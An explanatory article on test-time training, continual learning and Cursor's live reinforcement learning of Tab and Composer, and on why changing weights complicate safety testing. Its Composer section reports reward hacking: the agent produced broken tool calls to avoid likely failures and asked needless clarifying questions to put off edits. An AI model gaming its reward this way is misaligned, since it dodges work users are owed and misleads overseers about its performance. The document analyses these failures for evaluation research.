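Some methods reward the model for its answers instead of training it to predict the input. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) does this without access to the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely.

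Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, raised its score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The score rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Trained models could also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, because the votes improve as the model improves.

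The method fails when the most popular answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. In the first, the model's most likely answer is wrong, so more samples make the wrong result more certain. In the second, the most likely answer is right, but another answer wins by chance because the sample is small. For example, if a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 41% of votes with five samples, but only about 21% with 65.

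Voting would also be a strange reward signal for a game. A model that cooperates 60% of the time would earn a reward each time it cooperated, so training would push it towards always cooperating, even if that lowered its score in the game. In rock-paper-scissors, where good play is random, this training would make the model predictable.

TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, works on problems where a program can score any proposed solution. The model trains on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts in each, and many attempts start from good earlier ones. Since the aim is one excellent solution, the training objective favours rare high scores over a good average:

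J = log E[e^{βR}]

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts and β sets how strongly high scores count. Take β = 2. A policy that always scores 1 gets J = 2. A policy that scores 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has an average of only 0.5, but it gets J = 7.7.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b to improve on the best known results for most of the problems they tried, at a cost of around $500 per problem. On an Nvidia H100, their code for one standard calculation took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. They also lowered the best upper bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. They keep the solution and have no further use for the trained policy, so the result doesn't depend on whether the policy performs well on average or works on other problems.

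### What a reset preserves

| Method | What drives the update | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | Next-token loss on the text | One text |
| In-Place TTT | Match between keys and nearby tokens | One document |
| Next-token TTT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Match between keys and the next internal state | One prompt and its answer |
| TTT-Discover | Scores from a program | One problem |
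| TTRL | Agreement with the majority answer | Kept from question to question |

If the weights reset completely after each task, the starting weights and the update rule together still form one fixed policy, which testers can measure with the updates switched on. But the test has to run as long as real use. TTT-E2E makes its first update after 1,000 tokens, so a ten-round game whose whole record fits into 900 tokens would test only the starting weights. By the time a customer has given the same model 128,000 tokens, it has taken well over a hundred gradient steps. Testers therefore need tasks as long as the longest in normal use, and they should measure behaviour at several points during each task. The content of the tasks matters too, because a hundred updates on a novel lead to different weights than a hundred on a hostile negotiation.

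It is also easy to misjudge when the reset happens. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes test-time updates as typically lasting for a session. If a session covers five games against five opponents, the fifth opponent plays a model that has already trained on the first four games. Tests then need to cover the whole session, because testing single games will miss the effect. Fast weights also have to stay separate for each user, because if two customers' conversations shared them, one customer's text could affect the other's answers.

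TTRL updates a model's weights without resetting them between questions. Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark as a whole, going through the AIME questions 80 times, so the final answer to any one question also depended on what the model had learned from the others. Anyone can still test the original checkpoint, but its AIME score of 12.9% is a poor guide to the trained model, which scores 40.2%. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

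Developers have a reason to drop the reset, because experience from one task often helps with the next. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot controller that learned from its own video stream and improved much more when its weights did not reset. Chen and colleagues list methods that turn a model's reasoning into lasting memory, or that give it a periodic "sleep" phase to transfer recent experience into long-term weights. With methods like these, a test of the starting weights is out of date as soon as the model is in use.

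### Why lower perplexity does not show lasting memory

Most research on test-time training reports that updates lowered perplexity or raised scores on long texts. In July 2026, Song, Chen and colleagues argued in *Beyond Perplexity* that such results are weak evidence that a model can be told a fact or preference once and act on it later, which is what people often want from a learning assistant. A page of text repeats its topic, names and style many times, so a model can get better at predicting the next page without storing any particular fact from the previous one.

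They sort evidence into three levels. At the first, a model does better on the text or task it is training on. At the second, it shows signs of having stored information internally. The third requires later behaviour to change after the original text is gone, including when the question is worded differently, when time has passed or when newer information contradicts the old. They also look for locality, meaning that unrelated behaviour stays intact. Of the methods above, they place TTT layers, In-Place TTT, TTT-E2E and TTRL at the first level and TTT-Discover at the second. Most of the original papers never claimed to give an assistant lasting memory, so these rankings are not a criticism of them.

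Their experiment used invented facts about access codes that no model could have already known. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for one gradient step on a sentence stating a code, changing only a small set of added weights. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer fell by between 0.50 and 0.67, but no model produced the code in any of 48 trials, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. A fall of 0.67 nearly doubles the answer's probability, but if the code starts out very unlikely, it is still much less likely than the model's top answer.

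A stronger update to the smallest model did produce recall, in 72.9% of direct questions and 54.2% of reworded ones. But locality fell from 97.9% to 9.7%, so learning the code had disrupted nearly everything else the researchers checked. This is the same interference as in the worked example, on a larger scale. Storing the facts as text worked better in the easy case, where a simple search found the right fact and the model answered correctly 48 times out of 48. But when the researchers added misleading passages and reworded the stored fact, the search never ranked the right passage first.

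The experiment tested one simple way of updating small models that had not been prepared for such updates. It showed that an update can lower a model's loss without giving it any usable memory. The result does not rule out storing facts with better methods, and Song and colleagues say that stronger ones may succeed.

The same gap can arise in games, where a model that trains on the record of play may get better at predicting its opponent without playing any differently. This is much as GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but did not act on them. To test whether an update has changed how a model plays, researchers would have to clear the record from its context, keep the updated weights and start a new game against the same opponent.

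## Continual learning, in which weight changes last

Continual learning has an exact classical definition, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, set out in a survey. Data arrive as a series of tasks, and each task k has its own data distribution D_k and loss L_k. At step k the learner updates its weights on the current task, with little or no access to data from earlier ones. The goal is to keep

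Σ_{i≤k} E_{D_i}[L_i(θ_k)]

low. This is the sum of the average losses on every task so far, including those whose data the learner can no longer see.

Retraining a model periodically is easier because the developer still has the old data, can mix it with the new data, and can test the result before release. The developer also doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. Hou and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and others, who trained existing models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text mixed with a small share of the old text. The models lost almost none of their earlier performance.

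Stored notes last too, but deleting the file undoes their effect. A weight update can be undone only if someone saved the earlier weights, because each step changes many weights that the model also uses for other things. The survey proposes a wider definition of continual learning that includes memory files, skill libraries and evolving prompts, so an agent described as "learning continually" may only be updating its notes.

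### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A model with only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, is enough to show it. Suppose its loss on task A is

L_A = ½[9(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²]

Training on A ends at (1, 1), and an error in θ₁ adds nine times as much to the loss on A as the same error in θ₂. Task B only requires the two weights to add up to 4, so L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². Gradient descent on B alone moves both weights equally and stops at (2, 2). This solves B but raises the loss on A from 0 to 5. The point (1.2, 2.8) also solves B, with a loss on A of only 1.8, but training on B did not favor it because L_B has no term for task A.

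Some of the damage is unavoidable here, since no pair of weights solves both tasks perfectly. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity trade-off. The more easily a network changes, the faster it learns new tasks and the more it forgets old ones.

Language models can also lose abilities when they are trained further. In experiments that Hou and colleagues review, repeated fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) damaged domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage grew with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. On the TRACE benchmark, training on a series of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. For a tester, this is worse than a drop in general knowledge, because a model could pass a safety test and then lose the tested behaviour while learning something unrelated.

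Zheng and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that part of the measured drop in scores on old tasks was "spurious forgetting", in which the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

### Replay, penalties, adapters and separate memory

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that training again penalises forgetting. The old examples can come from storage, or a model can generate substitutes. Replay works only to the extent that these examples cover the behaviours the model should keep. A developer may have deleted old conversations for privacy reasons, and nobody has a complete list of those behaviours for a large model.

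Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, does without old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

Here θ*_A is the set of weights after training on A, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i. It is large when a small change in that weight would alter the model's behaviour on A a great deal. In the two-weight example, setting F to (9, 1), the curvature of the loss on A, gives these results:

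| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (2, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (1.18, 2.65) | 1.52 | 0.01 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.11, 1.95) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.02, 1.18) | 0.02 | 1.62 |

A weak penalty prevents most of the damage to A and barely affects learning B, because most of the change then happens in the less important weight. A strong penalty preserves A but prevents the model from learning B. The penalty matches the loss on A exactly in this example. In a real network, F is accurate only near the old weights and ignores interactions between weights, so the protection becomes less reliable as the weights move further from their old values.

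Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an adapter, BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is on, it affects every input, and the model can still forget. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but could never turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

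A fourth approach stores new knowledge in a separate part of the network. In sparse memory fine-tuning, from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), the network contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When new text arrives, the method updates only the slots that the network uses much more for this text than for ordinary training text. The researchers taught new facts to a model of 1.3 billion parameters and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, although all three methods had taught it the new facts about equally well. An 11% drop from one batch of facts is still large if a model has to learn a new batch every week.

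### Titans and Nested Learning

The best-known recent designs build learning into the network itself. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed at Google Research, adds a small memory network M to a model with short-range attention. As in the test-time training methods of the previous section, M learns to turn keys into values while the model reads. With the letters changed to match the earlier formulas, its update is

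S_t = β_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient measures surprise, meaning how far the new token differs from what the memory predicts. S_t carries some of that surprise forward, so the model also stores what comes just after an unexpected event. The factor α_t controls how much the memory forgets, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model computes all three coefficients from the current text. The largest version had 760 million parameters.

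Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design on a small scale because Google had not published its code. Adding the memory helped in their tests. On film recommendations, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below an established model's 0.45. They then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the data, and then slowly got worse. One explanation they offer is that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The result shows that weights can keep changing without the model learning anything useful, but the models were tiny and the inputs short, so it is weak evidence of what Titans could do at full size.

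Titans' memory also lasts only as long as its context. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, make this point about test-time training and test-time memorization in general, which they classify as in-context learning because the knowledge disappears with the text. Their alternative treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. A standard transformer has only two speeds, since attention responds to every token and the MLP layers never change after training. Their continuum memory system replaces each MLP layer with a chain of blocks. Block ℓ changes only once every C_ℓ tokens:

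θ^(ℓ) ← θ^(ℓ) − Σ η_t ∇L(θ^(ℓ); x_t), summed over the last C_ℓ tokens

Over 16,384 tokens of text, a fast block with C = 512 changes 32 times and a slow block with C = 8,192 changes twice. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this limits forgetting because knowledge overwritten in a fast block may still exist in a slower one, and training can then pass it back through the fast block's starting values. They do not prove that this happens. How long a change lasts depends on the design. In one variant, each fast block returns to its learned starting values when its context ends.

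Hope, their full model, combines the continuum memory with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its keys, values and learning rates. In the first of two sets of tests, they converted Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained them on 15 billion more tokens, and had them learn categories of text in sequence, such as 77 kinds of questions that customers ask a bank. The converted models beat EWC, ordinary in-context learning and a method with an external learner on all three datasets.

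In a harder test, the model learned two languages in context, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated both into English. In-context learning did much worse than it had on each language alone. Hope with three extra memory levels came close to those separate scores. This is the paper's most direct evidence that Hope reduces forgetting, though it covers only two tasks.

The second set used models trained from scratch. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense and language tasks, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. These tasks do not measure continual learning. Hope was much worse than the transformer at some kinds of exact recall. When a text of 16,000 tokens contained several similar entries and the model had to find the right one, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and the transformer 61.4%.

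Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning is not a breakthrough and is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said that people still prepare the training data, and that a capable learner would have to collect its own data from new experience and work out what problem it was solving. In the published tests, the researchers did choose every dataset and the order of the tasks. Behrouz himself said he doubted that the work was enough for continual learning. Chris Paxton, a roboticist, said Hope was far too small for practical use, although his figure of at most 1.3 billion parameters leaves out the converted Llama models.

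Some researchers would not use forgetting as the main measure. Christopher Kanan proposes maximizing what a model retains and carries over to new tasks per unit of computing (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 seminar). By that standard, a method that forgets only a little less could be valuable if it also needs little computing.

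### Moving context into weights

A model usually learns little from one gradient step on a sentence, as the experiment with invented access codes showed. SEAL (self-adapting language models) has the model write better training material first. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and asked it to write out the implications. They trained a LoRA adapter on this text, then asked questions about the passage without showing it. They then trained the model to write more like the versions that led to the best answers. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL, slightly better than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But SEAL does nothing to protect what the model already knows, and when the researchers applied many such edits in a row, the model got steadily worse on the earlier passages.

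*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes SDFT, a method for teaching a model new skills while preserving its old ones. SDFT uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked demonstration in its context. The student answers, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own answers, and the teacher is the same model with more information, training should need to change the weights less than ordinary fine-tuning, which uses other people's text that may differ greatly from the model's own. When one model was trained on three skills in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills as it added new ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each earlier skill dropped quickly once training moved to the next.

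The same idea underlies proposals for a "sleep" phase. While awake, a model would collect experience in its context, which is quick and does not damage its weights. During sleep, it would generate questions about that experience, answer them using the context, and train itself to give the same answers without the context. The context could then be cleared. Kanan and colleagues list this periodic distillation as a promising direction, mainly because it would stop the context from growing without limit. They report no experiments that test it.

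Sleep would matter for testing even if it worked perfectly. After sleep, an agent that had been through a hostile negotiation would have an empty context but changed weights. Resetting the prompt between games, as Akata and colleagues did, would no longer return the agent to its state before the first game.

### Weight updates compared with notes and prompts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared the two approaches on one model under one procedure. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, went through a series of stages, and each method made an update after every stage. Some methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a list of written lessons. Ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO changed the weights, the last two by learning from scores on the model's own answers. Cartridges,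 a compression method, left the weights frozen and distilled generated questions and answers into a stored cache, much like a sleep phase that writes somewhere other than the weights.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the model on every stage after each update. Let R_{i,j} be its accuracy on stage j after training on stage i. With K stages, backward transfer is

BWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{k<K} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

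It is negative when later training has damaged earlier skills. They tried four kinds of change in the environment, with agents based on Qwen models of 8 and 32 billion parameters for the last kind:

| What changes | Updates to text | Updates to weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three |
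| Individual facts, from monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow, noisy trend: share prices after company filings, 2015–2020 | GEPA and ACE got worse on future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years; GRPO got worse |
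| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions in an email app | ACE raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% (32B model) | Fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0% (8B model) |

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings, and that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. Notes did well in the email app, which the researchers consider closest to real use. The two columns of that row are not a fair comparison, since the models differ in size and the smaller one trained on successful runs by a stronger agent. Success also fell towards zero for both as tasks approached ten steps.

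Several other results are fragile. In the subject test, an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of what looks like lost knowledge may be spurious forgetting. The test on company filings used only 50 filings per year for evaluation, and few future years were left by the end of the sequence. If the 62% comes from a single year, it is less than two standard errors above a coin toss.

The Wikipedia result changed most on closer inspection. Many of the "changed facts" were only edits to formatting or wording. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. With these changes, ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT neither taught the model the new facts nor harmed its knowledge of the old ones. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last set of new facts, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's starting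 model before training.

The experiment also did not test SDFT as Shenfeld and colleagues designed it. Their teacher is a copy of the student with a demonstration in its context, but the experiment used the model from the previous stage. That teacher pulls the student back towards the previous model's answers, which should help with gradual trends and hurt when a fact has changed. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether notes could replace learning in the weights for a leading 2026 model, which can use its notes far better than an 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning off.

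### Whether a learner is still a fixed policy

The frozen-policy view has a strong defence even against lasting weight changes. Test-time training with a complete reset still amounts to one larger frozen policy, and the same argument works without the reset if h stands for everything the learner has processed since its starting weights θ₀. With U again as the update rule, the learner acts by

π_{U(θ₀,h)}(action | h)

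although the model itself reads only the part of h that is still in its context. If θ₀ and U are fixed, this whole expression is a fixed rule from histories to action probabilities. (Any randomness in training can be averaged into those probabilities.) Two copies that respond differently to the same message have simply had different histories, as the two copies with different notes had. On this account, the learner has one policy and testers have been describing its inputs too narrowly.

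The mathematics is correct, and Behrouz and colleagues hold a related view. They argue that there is no real boundary between training and use, and that pre-training is itself in-context learning with an enormous context. But the defence achieves little, because a fixed policy is useful only if a feasible test can reveal it. By the defence's reasoning, a network with random weights and the finished model trained from it follow one fixed policy over different histories, yet nobody would test the random network to find out how the finished model behaves.

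The length of the history is one obstacle. If an assistant trains on 1,000 conversations a day, each 2,000 tokens long, h contains 60 million tokens after 30 days, and a test of 128,000 tokens covers about 0.2% of that length. Testers never cover all the histories of a frozen model either, since even a ten-round prisoner's dilemma has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of moves. But 20 such games against a frozen player whose context is reset each time give the researcher 20 samples of one policy, while 20 games in a row against a learner give only one history out of about 10¹²⁰ possible ones.

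This obstacle is smaller if the learner forgets quickly. If α in Titans is fixed at 0.01, a stored item keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of its direct effect after 1,000 more tokens. A test of a few thousand tokens would then cover almost everything that matters. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such built-in decay, and continual learning aims to make useful changes last.

Other users' data cause a different problem when everyone shares the same weights, as in the commercial systems described in the next section. The earlier model cooperates only if it estimates the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player at above 1/17, about 6%. If it learned only from a tester who played 20 games as grim trigger, it would cooperate, as the copy with notes on 20 such players did. But if its weights were also updated on 980 games in which other people always defected, its estimate would be 21/1,002, about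 2%, and it would defect against the tester from the first move, for a reason the tester could not find in their own record.

The tester could average over what other users are likely to do, but that average fails if the users change or if some of them try to influence the model. Giving each user separate weights removes this problem but creates as many policies as there are users. Gabe Goodhart of IBM raises this as a question of security and consistency, since customers now trust a model partly because its weights stay the same.

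Researchers also cannot replay the history to see what would have happened if the model had acted differently. Some conversations are private or deleted, and even a complete log would record only how people responded to what the model did. If a changed model cooperates where the original defected, the log does not show how the opponent would have responded to cooperation. Researchers can rerun a learner against programs, which respond to whatever it does, but they cannot rerun its past interactions with customers.

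There is a partial way around all three problems. Past learning affects the model only through its current weights, so a developer who saves them as a checkpoint θ_t, along with any stored notes, can test the current model without knowing how it got there. But such a test cannot supply U(θ_t, h′) for future experience h′. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos in 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that keep learning after deployment, according to Transformer. If the weights change every night and the tests take a week, the deployed model will be seven updates past the checkpoint when the tests finish.

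## Models already trained on live use

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains two of its models on the reactions of people using them. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug, by reading and editing files and running commands. The results below come from Cursor's own posts, without independent verification.

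### How Tab learns from accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and it used to offer too many unwanted suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes two ways to fix this. One is a separate filter like the one GitHub Copilot used in 2022, which scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab's own weights so that the model would learn when to suggest nothing.

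In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

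Cursor updates the weights by a policy gradient, which estimates how the average reward J would change with the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π_θ(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action, and R is the reward. Each recorded action changes the weights in proportion to its reward, making that action more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. If users accept 10 of 100 similar suggestions, the rewards add up to 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, and Tab becomes less likely to make such suggestions. If they accept 40, the sum is +15, and Tab becomes more likely to make them.

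The average E covers actions the current model takes. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, and the old records don't show how users would have reacted to them. Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 steps a day. Jain does not describe any test a checkpoint has to pass between steps.

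The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so training mostly removed suggestions they would have rejected.

### A new Composer as often as every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer. It has four steps:

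1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

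The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

Most of Composer's training does not involve live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, on more code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer's behavior, such as writing vague requests, changing direction and losing patience, is much harder to simulate. Jackson and colleagues use live data mainly to make up for this difference between simulated and real users.

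One of the test suites in step 3, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public test SWE-bench, and has a much shorter description. CursorBench is probably a better check on coding than most public tests, but testing whether an update had made Composer more willing to cooperate with another agent would require a different test.

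In a comparison on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5 did better than the version without the training on all three measures that Jackson and colleagues report. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. A model could also improve on the first measure by avoiding difficult edits, since its remaining edits would be more likely to stay in the code, even if it had become less useful.

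### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues found two cases in Composer.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which has the same effect in the policy-gradient formula as a reward of 0. Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken tool call, at 0, is better than attempting the task. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

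In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the live product and changed the reward.

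Tab's reward is also 0 when it suggests nothing. This works as intended for Tab, because programmers often want no suggestion. But an agent that has just received a request is expected to act, and the same zero reward let Composer avoid hard work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work does not get done. This is a fair point about failures that users can see, but it applies less well to a model that learns to hide a bug or to sound more certain than it should, since a user may be satisfied at first and discover the problem much later. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects later versions to work for hours before they return to the user, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge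 a finished result.

The clarifying questions also matter for game studies because they show that training on coding feedback can change how an agent deals with people. The change can be gradual. If each update lowered the chance of an edit by a relative 1%, a comparison with the previous version might well miss it, but after 72 updates the chance would have fallen by more than half (0.99⁷² ≈ 0.48).

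### What stays fixed and for how long

Each Composer checkpoint is frozen while it is in service. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma takes minutes, so it would normally finish before the checkpoint changes, but a longer study would span several checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected games for 15 days. At one update every five hours, an agent built on Composer could have gone through 72 checkpoints in that time, and its average score would mix results from different policies.

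In Cursor's posts, Jackson and colleagues do not say how often the company actually ships a new checkpoint, whether users can see or choose which one they have, or whether an open session switches to the new one, all of which a tester would need to know. Switching mid-task is technically possible, since Composer 2's simulated training already updates weights partway through an attempt.

A player's own games would have little direct effect on the next checkpoint, because each cycle uses billions of tokens from other people. Two researchers who used Composer in the same hour would probably get the same policy, which would not be true if each had a personal model.

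Other developers can build the same kind of loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for an open-source version. Users accept or reject code completions, the system trains on their choices, and a comparison on live users determines whether the new model replaces the old one.

### Separate weights for each company

Engram, a start-up, wants to train a different set of weights for each team. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain the plan in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. The model would learn from a team's documents and conversations with agents, so that it knows the company's projects and habits as a long-serving employee would. Lin names Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners.

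Engram mostly trains adapters, which are small, removable additions to a model's weights. This requires access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to work with, though Biderman says owners of closed models could also take part.

| | Composer | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | All the weights | Mostly adapters |
| What drives the change? | Users' reactions to the agent's work | A team's documents, conversations and feedback |
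| How long does it last? | It carries over into later checkpoints | As long as the team keeps the adapter |
| Who shares it? | Everyone who gets Composer through Auto | One team |

Lin argues for separate weights mainly because customers want incompatible things. If two companies want a task done in opposite ways, any default in a shared model will fail one of them. Much of what a company wants its model to learn is also private. Cursor may move in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues write that they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

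A tester might learn little about one team's model from results on another's, even if both started from the same checkpoint on the same day.

### Why separate weights are still rare

Biderman's explanation is that the leading laboratories put most of their money and staff into a single, more capable general model and treat memory mainly as a product feature. There are also practical obstacles.

The first is the memory and time needed to serve the models. To produce a token, a server has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve a batch of users. For example, a model of 8 billion parameters might occupy 16 GB and run on a processor with 80 GB of memory that reads 3,200 GB a second. One reading takes 5 milliseconds and can produce a token for each of 64 users. If each user had their own full copy, the copies would need 1,024 GB, and a single processor would take 320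 milliseconds to read them one after another.

Adapters avoid most of this overhead. Adding a rank-8 adapter to each of 224 matrices of the size used in the previous section's example takes about 29 MB per user. The adapters for all 64 users take up 1.9 GB, and reading them adds about 0.6 milliseconds. Existing server software can already handle users with different adapters in one batch. The overhead grows with model size and adapter rank, and the server has to fetch each user's adapter before it can run that user's request. Still, serving overhead alone does not rule out personal weights.

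Whether training saves computation overall is harder to judge. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, or somewhat less with an adapter, but Engram says the model then has less to read later. Biderman claims a reduction of up to a hundredfold in tokens, though his example, 100 tokens where a leading model would use 100,000, is a thousandfold. In that example, one pass of training on 10 million tokens of documents would take as much computation as reading 30 million tokens, which a team would save after about 300 questions. If Engram had to train on ten times as much material, including rewritten versions of the documents, it would take about 3,000 questions. These estimates assume that the trained model answers as well as one that reads the documents, and that the documents stay current. Biderman says that constantly changing facts are hard to put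 into weights.

A single user also produces very little feedback. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with billions of tokens and that training needs large batches. To detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 28% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 3,500 suggestions from each version. A user who saw 100 suggestions a day would take 35 days to see that many from one version. Engram avoids part of this problem by learning from documents, which contain far more information than a record of what a user accepted.

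Any of these updates can also damage other abilities, through the forgetting described in the previous section. Cursor tests one new checkpoint for all its users, but a provider with a million personal models could not run a full test suite on each one every day, and each could regress in different ways. Adapters help because the provider can switch off a faulty one and return to a base model it has already tested, but the user then loses everything the adapter had learned.

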